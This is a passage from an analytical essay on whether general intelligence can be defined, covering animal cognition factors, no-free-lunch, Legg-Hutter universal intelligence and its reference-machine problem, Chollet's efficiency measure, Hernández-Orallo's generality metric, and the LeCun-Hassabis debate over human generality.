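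Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided this problem by looking at the correlations directly. They combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), far weaker than the correlations in Spearman's table. The average is above zero, so there seems to be a positive manifold in animals, but it is weak, since a correlation of 0.185 means that an animal's score on one test accounts for about 3% of the variance on another.

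Poirier and colleagues warn that reducing many measures to a few components can produce spurious results if researchers do it incorrectly. The formula for the first component shows why its share of the variance is easy to misread. For six tests that correlate at 0.185, it gives

$$\frac{1+5\times0.185}{6}\approx0.32$$

This 32% is about what six unrelated tests would give in a sample of 16 animals, so a researcher could not tell a weak general factor from chance from the percentage alone.

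The real correlations may be stronger than 0.185, because animal tests are often unreliable. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports that pheasants' scores on similar colour problems were only weakly related. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, where 1 is perfectly repeatable, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. Better tests might therefore reveal more of a general factor, which is a reason to collect more data but not evidence that the factor exists.

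### Comparing species

General factors look much stronger between species than within them. In 2006 Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates, covering nine kinds of task. Their general factor predicted 85% of the rankings. In 2011 Reader and colleagues counted reports of 62 primate species innovating, learning socially, using tools, deceiving and extracting hidden food, and one factor explained 65% of the variance. The two factors correlated with each other and with brain size. But Burkart and colleagues caution that a factor explains more of the variance when the animals sampled differ more, so these percentages are not comparable with those from a single species.

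A more closely matched comparison gave a weaker result. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) analysed the individual scores of 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks in four domains. The animals had to resist a tempting mistake, remember where food was, keep track of it as an experimenter moved the cups, or choose the cloth or string attached to it. Differences between species that held across all four domains, the study's measure of G, explained 17% of the variance. Species' strengths and weaknesses in particular domains explained another 17%. The remaining 66% was error, which is not surprising because each animal had only one to three trials on many of the tasks.

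Spider monkeys were the best at choosing the right cloth or string, while orangutans were the best at restraining themselves. The great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. The general differences between species were as large as the domain-specific ones, so Burkart and colleagues go too far when they describe these results as inconsistent with G. Amici and colleagues conclude that the primate mind is at least partly modular and that general and specific abilities can coexist. They also admit that the general part may reflect a skill that all the tasks require, such as working memory.

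Any ranking of species also depends on whether the tests were fair. Among marmosets and their relatives, females have solved more problems than males, but males pay more attention to possible danger and are less interested in food. When researchers accounted for how much attention each animal paid to the task, the difference disappeared. If motivation can produce a false difference between the sexes, it can easily produce one between species.

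Small details of a test also matter. In a memory test with two hiding places, an animal that guesses gets food half the time, so it has less reason to remember than it would with more hiding places. Transparent plastic barriers confuse several species, so a self-control test that uses one may partly measure whether the animal understands the barrier. In Amici and colleagues' data, different people had tested different species. When the researchers analysed only the three monkey species that one person had tested, the domain-specific effect remained, at 13%.

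Researchers can reduce some of these problems by choosing tasks carefully. In *reversal learning*, an animal first learns which of two objects brings a reward. Once the animal has reached a set standard, the experimenter switches the reward to the other object. Poor eyesight may slow the first stage, but it should matter less in the second, since the animal has already shown that it can tell the objects apart. Burkart and colleagues find it reassuring that this task had the strongest association with Deaner's G.

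However, no test design can settle which tasks belong in the comparison. Amici and colleagues point out that Deaner's collection included tool use, at which great apes are especially good, but hardly any tests of self-control. A different mix of tasks might change the ranking. Arden and Zietsch (2017) also urge caution about ranking species, remarking that "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat" in their commentary *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

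### Does a general factor show a general ability?

Arden and Zietsch's main objection would apply even if every test were fair. Random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to harm all of them. Animals with more harmful mutations would then do slightly worse on tests of memory, navigation and self-control, even if a separate module handled each one. Arden and Zietsch therefore predict that researchers will find g in most species, whether or not those species have general intelligence. The hundred computers raised the same problem, since their scores correlated only because some had faster processors.

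They note that harmful mutations could not explain G, which must have another cause, such as differences in brain size. In *General intelligence is an emerging property, not an evolutionary puzzle*, Ramus (2017) offers an explanation of both factors. Each gene that is active in the brain usually influences several brain functions, and each function influences several abilities, so when two species evolve apart, they are likely to differ in many abilities at once. On this account, independently evolved modules would produce a stable G because they are built from shared parts, contrary to what Burkart and colleagues had argued. Explaining how each ability evolved would also be enough to explain how general intelligence evolved.

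Shuker, Barrett and colleagues make a more basic criticism in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017). They think correlations tell us little or nothing about whether a mental process is "domain-general", because correlations describe how performance varies, whereas "domain-general" describes what a process can do. They add that nobody can meaningfully define the supposed general ability without the correlations meant to prove it exists. The first point is right, but the second goes too far, because Burkart and colleagues define general intelligence as reasoning ability and flexible behaviour, and propose ways to check whether g or G measures it.

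Some of those checks have produced stronger evidence. Training mice on demanding working memory tasks improved their general scores, largely by improving their selective attention. Training does not remove harmful mutations, so mutations cannot explain the improvement. A process that many tasks use could explain it, much as in Kovacs and Conway's theory of human test scores. But one of the main experiments involved only 29 mice, and Arslan and colleagues point out that similar training studies in people have not established such wide benefits.

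Other researchers who find a general factor often interpret it cautiously. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until further tests support it. Banerjee and colleagues think tamarins could have both g and highly specialised modules, because some general property of brain tissue might affect how well every module works.

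### Animals as a model of generality

A more direct test for a general capacity is whether an animal can use what it learned in one domain to solve a problem in another. Burkart and colleagues recommend this test, but their review found that researchers had not yet used it to check what g measures in rodents or primates. In *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g*, Pepperberg (2017) describes an example from her work with parrots. After learning to say "none" when two objects had no similarity or no difference, a parrot used the word without further training when neither of two objects was bigger. It later used "none" when no set in a collection had a particular number of objects.

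Evidence like this does not depend on differences between individuals, so even one animal can provide it. It shows that a brain very unlike ours can use knowledge flexibly to some extent, although a parrot that people have taught to speak is not typical. The evidence does not show how far this ability extends, because a bird that applies "none" to size and number may be unable to apply its knowledge to most other problems.

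Animals can provide examples of different degrees of flexibility and of how general and specialised abilities work together. Arden and Zietsch think it is obvious that raccoons are more general than koalas, and they explain such differences by the problems each species faces and the trade-offs involved in solving them. They think even human intelligence is not completely general, since we cannot picture shapes in more than three dimensions. But animals do not provide a single scale on which to place a machine. Someone who wanted to build a machine as general as a raccoon could study how raccoons apply old skills to new problems, but would still have to decide which problems the machine should be able to solve.

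## Can generality be defined without reference to any species?

Some computer scientists have avoided choosing which problems count by defining generality mathematically, over every possible problem and for any kind of agent. The best-known definition of this kind is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe as "non-anthropocentric", meaning that it does not take humans as the standard.

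### Why all problems cannot count equally

The *no-free-lunch theorem* rules out the most obvious approach, which is to average an agent's performance over all problems, weighted equally. The best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, applies to programs that search for the best solution to a problem. Another version applies to learning.

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and let F be the set of all functions that assign an output to every input. A learner L sees the correct outputs for some of the inputs and predicts the rest. Write err(L, f) for the share of unseen inputs it gets wrong when the true function is f. Then for any two learners,

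$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathrm{err}(L_1,f)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathrm{err}(L_2,f)$$

For example, if a lamp was on from Monday to Wednesday and a learner has to predict Thursday and Friday, there are four possibilities: on-on, on-off, off-on and off-off. A learner that expects the lamp to stay on gets two, one, one and zero days right, an average of one. A learner that expects it to go off gets zero, one, one and two, also an average of one. Guessing at random averages one as well.

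The theorem depends on giving every function the same weight, and almost all functions have no pattern. For instance, fewer than one in a thousand strings of ones and zeros can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A uniform average therefore covers worlds in which the past is nearly always useless for predicting the future. If the real world has regularities, some learners can do better than others on the problems that arise in it.

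Majumdar takes the theorem to rule out universal learners, just as the halting problem rules out universal problem-solvers. That is correct if "universal" means covering every conceivable function. But a learner could be hopeless at patternless problems and still be good at everything from cooking to chemistry. Some critics nevertheless use the theorem to argue that no mind can be general. The theorem does show that a definition of generality must give some problems more weight than others, and must justify those weights.

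### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler problems more weight. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence and picked out what these had in common: an individual, an environment, and success at some goal. In their mathematical version, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent responds with an action. The agent doesn't need eyes, hands or language. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a good learner will notice if they are not.

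An agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
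- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by the environment's weight and adds up the results.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but test-makers would mark that answer wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

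Legg and Hutter's weights express what it is reasonable to expect before seeing the evidence, not how often each environment occurs in the world, as one of their examples shows. A man puts twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will keep saying yes, but in round 13 the man plans to shoot the player for saying yes. A dim player who says no survives. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

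The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward only in chess, which has a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. The perfect agent, AIXI, considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

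Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they thought people might not do much better than some learning algorithms. So a definition that favours no species may not give a high score to people, the standard example of general intelligence. Nobody can calculate the true scores of people or machines, because no program can compute K for every environment. A practical test would have to approximate K and use a sample of environments.

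### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent X does well in A and badly in B, and agent Y does the reverse. If the shortest program for A has one bit and the shortest for B has three, A has a weight of 1/2 and B has a weight of 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Total if A has weight 1/2 and B 1/8 | Total if the weights are swapped |
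|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1625 | 0.4625 |

X is nearly three times as intelligent as Y with one set of weights and about a third as intelligent with the other. The right weights depend on the reference machine. A programming language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in one word, while another language might need several pages.

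*Universal Intelligence* treats this as a minor problem. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first runs a translator program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a ten-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example above, a two-bit change to each program was enough to reverse the ranking.

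*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how serious the problem is by proving the most damaging result about Hutter's own measure. The proof starts with any policy a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and constructs an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight.

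An AIXI that uses this machine will do nothing for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing nothing, because it calculates that any other action will probably be disastrous. It will never discover the error, since the threatening environment and an ordinary one produce the same observations as long as the agent obeys. A program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence receives the right answer after every mistake, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of errors. An agent does not get this correction, because it never observes what would have happened if it had acted differently.

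An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score as close as you like to the minimum when the measure uses another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum if the measure uses the right machine. Leike and Hutter call the intelligence score "entirely subjective".

A defender of the measure could object that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines can imitate one another, but the long-run average his method needed does not exist. Allowing only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine would require someone to choose the standard, and it would still admit some bad machines. For example, a machine that makes AIXI follow a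 fixed policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward can imitate the original machine with a translator of only seven bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but it is also short if the policy is to do nothing.

Ranking agents across all computable environments requires weighting those environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any policy someone can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival. The crude table-keeping learner, for example, loses to Deep Blue in some environments. No one has derived a unique set of weights from mathematics alone.

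### Measuring learning instead of results

An agent can also score highly on universal intelligence through memorisation. In the version that Leike and Hutter analyse, later rewards count for less, so an agent can come as close as you like to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first moves in a sufficiently long table. The table would be impossibly large in practice, but it could not work anything out, so a high score does not prove that an agent has a general capacity.

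The AI researcher François Chollet's definition deals with memorisation directly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The measure takes account of *priors* (what the system knew or had built in at the start), its experience, and how far the new situations differ from the ones it has practised. In simplified form,

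$$\text{intelligence}=\text{average over tasks of }\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Suppose two programs both reach a skill of 0.8 on a puzzle with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 20 bits of relevant knowledge. One needs 980 bits of examples and the other needs 80. Their scores are 0.4/1,000 and 0.4/100, so the second is ten times as intelligent on this task, though an ordinary test would show no difference. The giant lookup table would do badly because it gets all its skill from what its makers put in.

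Legg and Hutter had noticed a related problem when they asked whether a child, who may learn faster but know much less, is as intelligent as an adult. They thought that solving a hard problem immediately reflected experience, and that intelligence meant adapting as quickly as the problem allowed. Chollet goes further by dividing by experience in his measure of intelligence.

Chollet's definition refers to a species, and he does not claim otherwise. *On the Measure of Intelligence* ties every measure of intelligence to a scope of tasks, and concludes that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it similar prior knowledge. The need for a scope doesn't by itself imply that the scope must be human. One could use the same formula to measure how efficiently a machine learns the tasks a crow faces, starting from what a young crow knows. Choosing the human scope is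 reasonable for people who want machines that can do human things.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition and adds that a more intelligent system must also be more general, because it can learn a wider range of skills. This does not follow, because a program might learn any new board game in ten minutes and be unable to learn anything else. It would be very efficient, but its generality would depend on how much of the scope consisted of board games.

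Intelligence may also involve more than efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A surgeon who learned slowly over thirty years but can now handle almost any emergency seems to have something that the formula leaves out.

To test his idea, Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. Aguilera Briones points out that the benchmark compares AI systems with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle, and that it may measure aptitude for this kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. If so, a score would be less informative than the broad definition suggests.

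### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think "general intelligence" combines two separate properties. *Capability* is how far an agent gets as problems become harder, and *generality* is how consistently it solves problems up to that level. An assistant that can do many simple things and nothing difficult would have high generality and low capability.

Their measure starts from difficulty, which is different from the complexity that Legg and Hutter use. An environment can be extremely complex and still be easy, for instance if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Let h be a level of difficulty and ψ(h) the share of problems at that level that the agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve, and M gives more weight to success on harder problems:

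$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh,\qquad M=\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

The *spread* of the agent's successes is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and its generality is 1/S. The spread is zero, and generality is infinite, when the agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and half the problems at each level are verbal. Anna solves every problem up to level 5 and none above it. Ben solves all the verbal problems and no spatial ones.

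| | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 12.5 | √(25 − 25) = 0 | infinite |
| Ben | 5 | 25 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 |

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally capable, but only Anna is general. If you know how hard a problem is, you can predict whether Anna will solve it. To predict whether Ben will, you also need to know what the problem is about.

Unlike g, this measure can apply to a single individual. When 496 people attempted a set of mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in their results, yet some of the people were very general by this measure. The hundred clones were an extreme case of the same pattern.

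The results don't always favour humans. On letter-series problems, a program that looked for arithmetic progressions was more capable but less general than the person it was compared with, because it could solve some hard series of that type but not easy ones of other types. On a different test, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. This is some evidence that the measure does not just reward resemblance to humans.

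But someone has to decide how difficult each problem is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied two measures of difficulty to the results of 419 programs that identified iris species from the size of the flowers. The first depended on how many similar flowers belonged to another species, and the second on how many questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower. Under the first measure, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a type of decision tree. Under the second, other programs ranked highest for capability and generality.

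Researchers can estimate difficulty from how well other agents perform, but if those agents are people, the measure again refers to a species. They can also calculate difficulty from the resources needed to find a solution. For the letter series, the team used a quantity based on the length and running time of programs, and calculating that quantity again requires a reference machine.

The results also depend on the mix of problems at each level. If four-fifths of the problems were verbal instead of half, Ben's capability would rise from 5 to 8, while Anna's would stay at 5. Separating capability from generality clarifies what a claim of general intelligence is about, but it does not determine which problems should count.

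### Does it follow that AGI is undefined?

Majumdar makes the task distribution part of the definition of AGI. In his January 2026 paper, he sets out nine requirements, including breadth, transfer between tasks, robustness and tool use, and then derives several theorems of varying strength.

Majumdar's main theorem is that an agent can qualify as an AGI under one task distribution and fail under another. The proof assumes only that the agent does better on some tasks than on others. It puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly. The proof is sound for breadth, but it also reveals a weakness in the definition. The breadth requirement is supposed to exclude systems that are good at only one thing, but a chess program meets it if chess is the only task with any weight. Naming a distribution therefore does not guarantee generality, because the distribution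 may be narrow.

He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI, but his proof does not show this. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, the proof has to shift more than 5% of the weight to a task that the agent fails. A smaller shift is enough only if the agent was already failing on some tasks. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks, for example, still qualifies as an AGI after any shift of up to about 4%, so a system with a comfortable margin is less fragile than he suggests. The proof that robustness is impossible has a similar flaw, since it works only if the definition allows no failures.

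The theorem on transfer limits how much a system's average performance on practice tasks can differ from its performance on new tasks from the same distribution. With n practice tasks, the expected gap is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information about those tasks the system has absorbed. If I is 1 and n is 200, the expected gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller I lowers this limit, which makes success in practice more reliable evidence that a system will do well on new tasks. Majumdar mistakenly infers the opposite, that success in practice can't be reliable evidence when I is small. The theorem also doesn't cover transfer to a different distribution.

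Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs do. The theorem depends on some programs running forever, but Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks that each end within a set time, a checker could in principle run the agent on all of them. With infinitely many tasks, the question might still be undecidable, but he would need another proof. Even a valid proof would not rule out verifying a particular system or gathering good statistical evidence about it.

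So the paper does not establish that general intelligence is inherently fragile or impossible to verify. His point that a claim of generality needs a task distribution still holds, and Leike and Hutter's results also support it.

### Does naming the tasks bring human interests back?

Naming a task distribution supplies the missing reference, and people do not need to agree on its exact weights. Majumdar allows a claim to cover a class of distributions. In the example of agents X and Y, X wins whenever environment A has more weight than B, so two people who disagree about how much more A matters can still agree that X is better. It would be reasonable to call a system more general if it did better under every weighting that anyone had a serious reason to use, even though some contrived weighting would always reverse the result.

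But simplicity supplies "a serious reason to use" a weighting only after someone has chosen a reference machine. An animal's life could also supply a reason, if someone wanted a machine that could cope with a raccoon's problems. In practice, most people who want AGI want it for human purposes, so human interests will usually determine which tasks count and how broad the range should be.

This makes generality relative to human interests, but it does not make the human mind the model for AGI. A city might want one system that can forecast floods, schedule buses, translate official letters and find leaks in water pipes. The city would choose these tasks because its residents need them, but the system could do them in ways that no brain does, and the pass mark could be far above or below what a person can achieve. The formal definitions can do without humans as a template or a standard of performance,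 but they still depend on somebody having a reason to care about some problems more than others.

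## Is the human mind general or specialised?

Defining AGI by reference to people assumes that human intelligence is general. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun denied this in December 2025 on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "general intelligence" is used to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He considers people's sense that their intelligence is general an illusion.

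Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general". Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

### The case against human generality

In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

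1. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and handling objects.
2. People are bad at many other tasks, however much they practise.
3. They don't notice this, because they judge ability by comparing themselves with one another and cannot perceive their own blind spots.
4. A general intelligence would not be confined to a narrow range of tasks.
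5. So people are not generally intelligent, and neither is an AI system whose only standard is what people can do.

Their main example for the second step is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history. He is good compared with other people, but writing a program that plays far better is no longer difficult. LeCun says this is because people don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Some animals also have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation.

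In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' terms, Carlsen's defeats by chess programs are evidence about people's capability at chess, not their generality. A program that beats him may be unable to do anything else.

The third step is too strong. People know that they are bad at chess and can't echolocate, and they have used instruments to discover ultraviolet light and radio waves, which they can't see. People can clearly detect some of their blind spots, though there may be others that nobody has found.

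Goldfeder and colleagues raise a stronger objection when they say that calling humans general is circular. If "general" means "able to do what people do", then people are general by definition, and we learn nothing about them by saying so. Anyone defending the claim needs a standard of breadth that people could have failed to meet. But the fourth step also needs a standard, because it depends on how narrow a range has to be before it rules out generality.

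### Counting functions

In an earlier interview, *Yann LeCun* (AI Podcast Clips), LeCun used a counting argument to show how narrow the human range is. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain has to learn to recognise some pattern in them. It then needs a rule, called a *Boolean function*, that answers yes or no for every possible combination of on and off fibres.

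With n fibres there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a rule assigns yes or no to each one, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. Two fibres, for example, have four combinations and allow 16 rules. The transcript gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of rules for a million fibres, but that is the number of combinations. LeCun concludes that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, so people are "ridiculously specialized".

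The calculation is easy to do for a small system. If B bits are enough to describe everything a system has built in and has learned, there are at most 2^B different descriptions, and each one fixes at most one rule. The share of all rules that the system could ever follow is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^B}{2^{2^n}}=2^{\,B-2^n}$$

With 20 inputs and 1,000 bits, this is 2^(1,000 − 1,048,576), or 2^(−1,047,576). Written as a decimal, it has more than 315,000 zeros after the point.

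Adding memory hardly helps, because a system needs 2ⁿ bits to be able to follow any rule with n inputs. Doubling its memory therefore lets it handle only one more input. With a million fibres as inputs, it would need 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

This limit applies to every finite system, including crows, laptops and any AI. The argument therefore can't show that people are more specialised than machines, or that a machine could avoid being specialised in the same sense. Goldfeder and colleagues still use this argument in their reply to Hassabis, writing that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.

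Like nearly all the functions covered by the no-free-lunch theorem, nearly all of these rules have no pattern to learn, so failing at them is weak evidence of how a system performs in the real world. At a panel held by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), a speaker described the exponential growth as a puzzle about both deep learning and human learning, since each may need a huge number of parameters to represent a function with many inputs.

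LeCun's interview also contains a better argument. If a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random order, points close together in the world would send signals to distant parts of the visual cortex, where most connections are local. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has done the experiment, but if he is right, people differ from some machines, because a program with no built-in assumptions about neighbouring points would learn equally well from shuffled and unshuffled images.

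Even so, a person can do more than the visual cortex can. Chollet argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He accepted that the brain's movement areas might be that inflexible, but he expected that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, or could train a program to do it.

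The same kind of workaround would succeed with the shuffled nerve. A researcher with recordings from the fibres could look for pairs that usually switch on together, infer that they come from neighbouring points, and write a program to put the picture back in order. The person can find another way to do a task that a specialised part of the brain fails at.

### What Turing machines prove

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but his claim is about what the brain could do without practical limits. A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can. Hassabis describes brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, and says such a system is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)".

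This argument has some merit. In principle, a person with a pencil and endless paper could carry out any computation by working through the program one instruction at a time. But so could a 1980s home computer with endless extra storage, and nobody thinks that it has general intelligence. The argument would count almost every computer as general, whereas the counting argument would count nothing as general.

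Learning is also harder than following instructions. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* explains that no predictor a computer can run can learn every sequence a computer can generate. For any such predictor, a computer can generate a sequence in which each binary digit is the opposite of the one predicted, so the predictor is wrong every time. A predictor can learn all sequences up to a given complexity, but if that level is high, the predictor must also be very complex.

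So Hassabis's claim about learning "anything" is false if he means that one system could learn every computable pattern. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that abilities under ideal conditions matter less than what people can do with limited time, memory and attention. Hassabis's other reply is about real people. He thinks it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

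### The argument from aircraft and submarines

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, develop the same idea in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface, but people have flown faster and gone deeper in metal vehicles. Natural selection never favoured early humans for skill at designing aircraft, so people can't have an instinct for it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that selection for solving ancestral problems somehow produced minds that can solve many other kinds of problem.

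The argument works well against the idea that each human skill has its own evolved module, but it doesn't show that the mind has a single general mechanism, and MIRI doesn't claim it does. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), which Soares wrote, says general intelligence presumably consists of several faculties working together, and that these make people much more versatile than chimpanzees.

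Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can't match the best chess programs and that human intelligence is not universal. They treat generality as a matter of degree and admit that it has no mature formal theory. They advise asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice memorises the routes she needs in a new town and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to a new place or plan a route around traffic. Beth's knowledge is reusable, as Shevlin and colleagues' definition of a general capacity requires.

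MIRI's reply to Chollet makes the idea of degrees more precise by comparing ways to predict a series of coin flips. A rigid rule might always give heads a probability of 0.73. *Laplace's rule of succession* instead learns from the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

If a biased coin has produced 7 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of 8/102, or about 0.08, while the rigid rule still gives 0.73. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule will also be close to 0.73 after a couple of hundred flips. But Laplace's rule can't detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Its estimate settles near one third for every flip, whereas a person soon learns to predict the next one.

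Solomonoff induction is at the top of the order. It considers every computable pattern and gives simpler ones more weight, much as universal intelligence does with environments. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if its predictions eventually become correct on all computable patterns, and says this is not hard to achieve in theory. However, no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly.

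Each step in this order adds patterns that the previous method could not learn, and Yudkowsky argues that none of the methods need do much worse than guessing when there is no pattern. On this account, one method can be more general than another without the human range being the standard. The account assumes that the world contains regularities, but so does any attempt to learn. However, the order is informal, and comparing methods on coin flips is much simpler than comparing whole minds. An octopus can do better than people at many of the tasks octopuses face, so people count as more general only if the comparison covers a wide enough variety of problems.

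### How much of this is one person's mind?

Building a submarine takes many people, along with mines, factories, universities and centuries of written records, so the comparison with the falcon sets one bird against a civilisation. If most of the achievement is due to the civilisation, it is weaker evidence of how general any one mind is.

Culture can produce things that no individual could. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a population over generations, can produce far better solutions than any one genius. One of its examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. A person who skipped a step to save effort might not notice the danger, because small amounts of the poison have no taste and do serious harm over time. OpenEvo's *Cumulative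 Culture* describes a 2019 experiment in which people improved a device over several rounds of copying and tinkering without really understanding its physics.

In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) tried to separate individual reasoning from learning in groups. They gave students 45 minutes to play a computer game that started with six basic resources. Combining the right items produced new ones, such as tools for cutting down trees, and eventually a totem pole. Some students played alone, and others in groups of six, where they could see what their groupmates had made and how. For comparison, simple programs tried combinations at random.

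| Average score | Alone | In a group of six | Gain in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 51 | 99 | about 2 times |
| Students | 181 | 1,461 | about 8 times |

Only 18% of the students who played alone managed to build a totem, compared with 87% of those in groups. But these lone students scored nearly twice as much as the groups of programs. They had good ideas about what to try. Between them, the 60 lone students tested only 20 of the 209 possible combinations on their first attempt, though none of these worked.

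A group of six had six times as much thinking time as a lone player, so some of its advantage came from extra labour. In another version of the experiment, groups of six could see one another's inventions but not the recipes for them, and they averaged 654 points. Letting groups of the same size see the recipes as well more than doubled the score.

The lone students also drew on culture, since they had grown up with axes and paint and could guess what these were for. Derex and Boyd suspect that everyday intuitions about physics helped too, and expect reasoning to give less of an advantage in tasks whose workings are harder to see, such as building a kayak.

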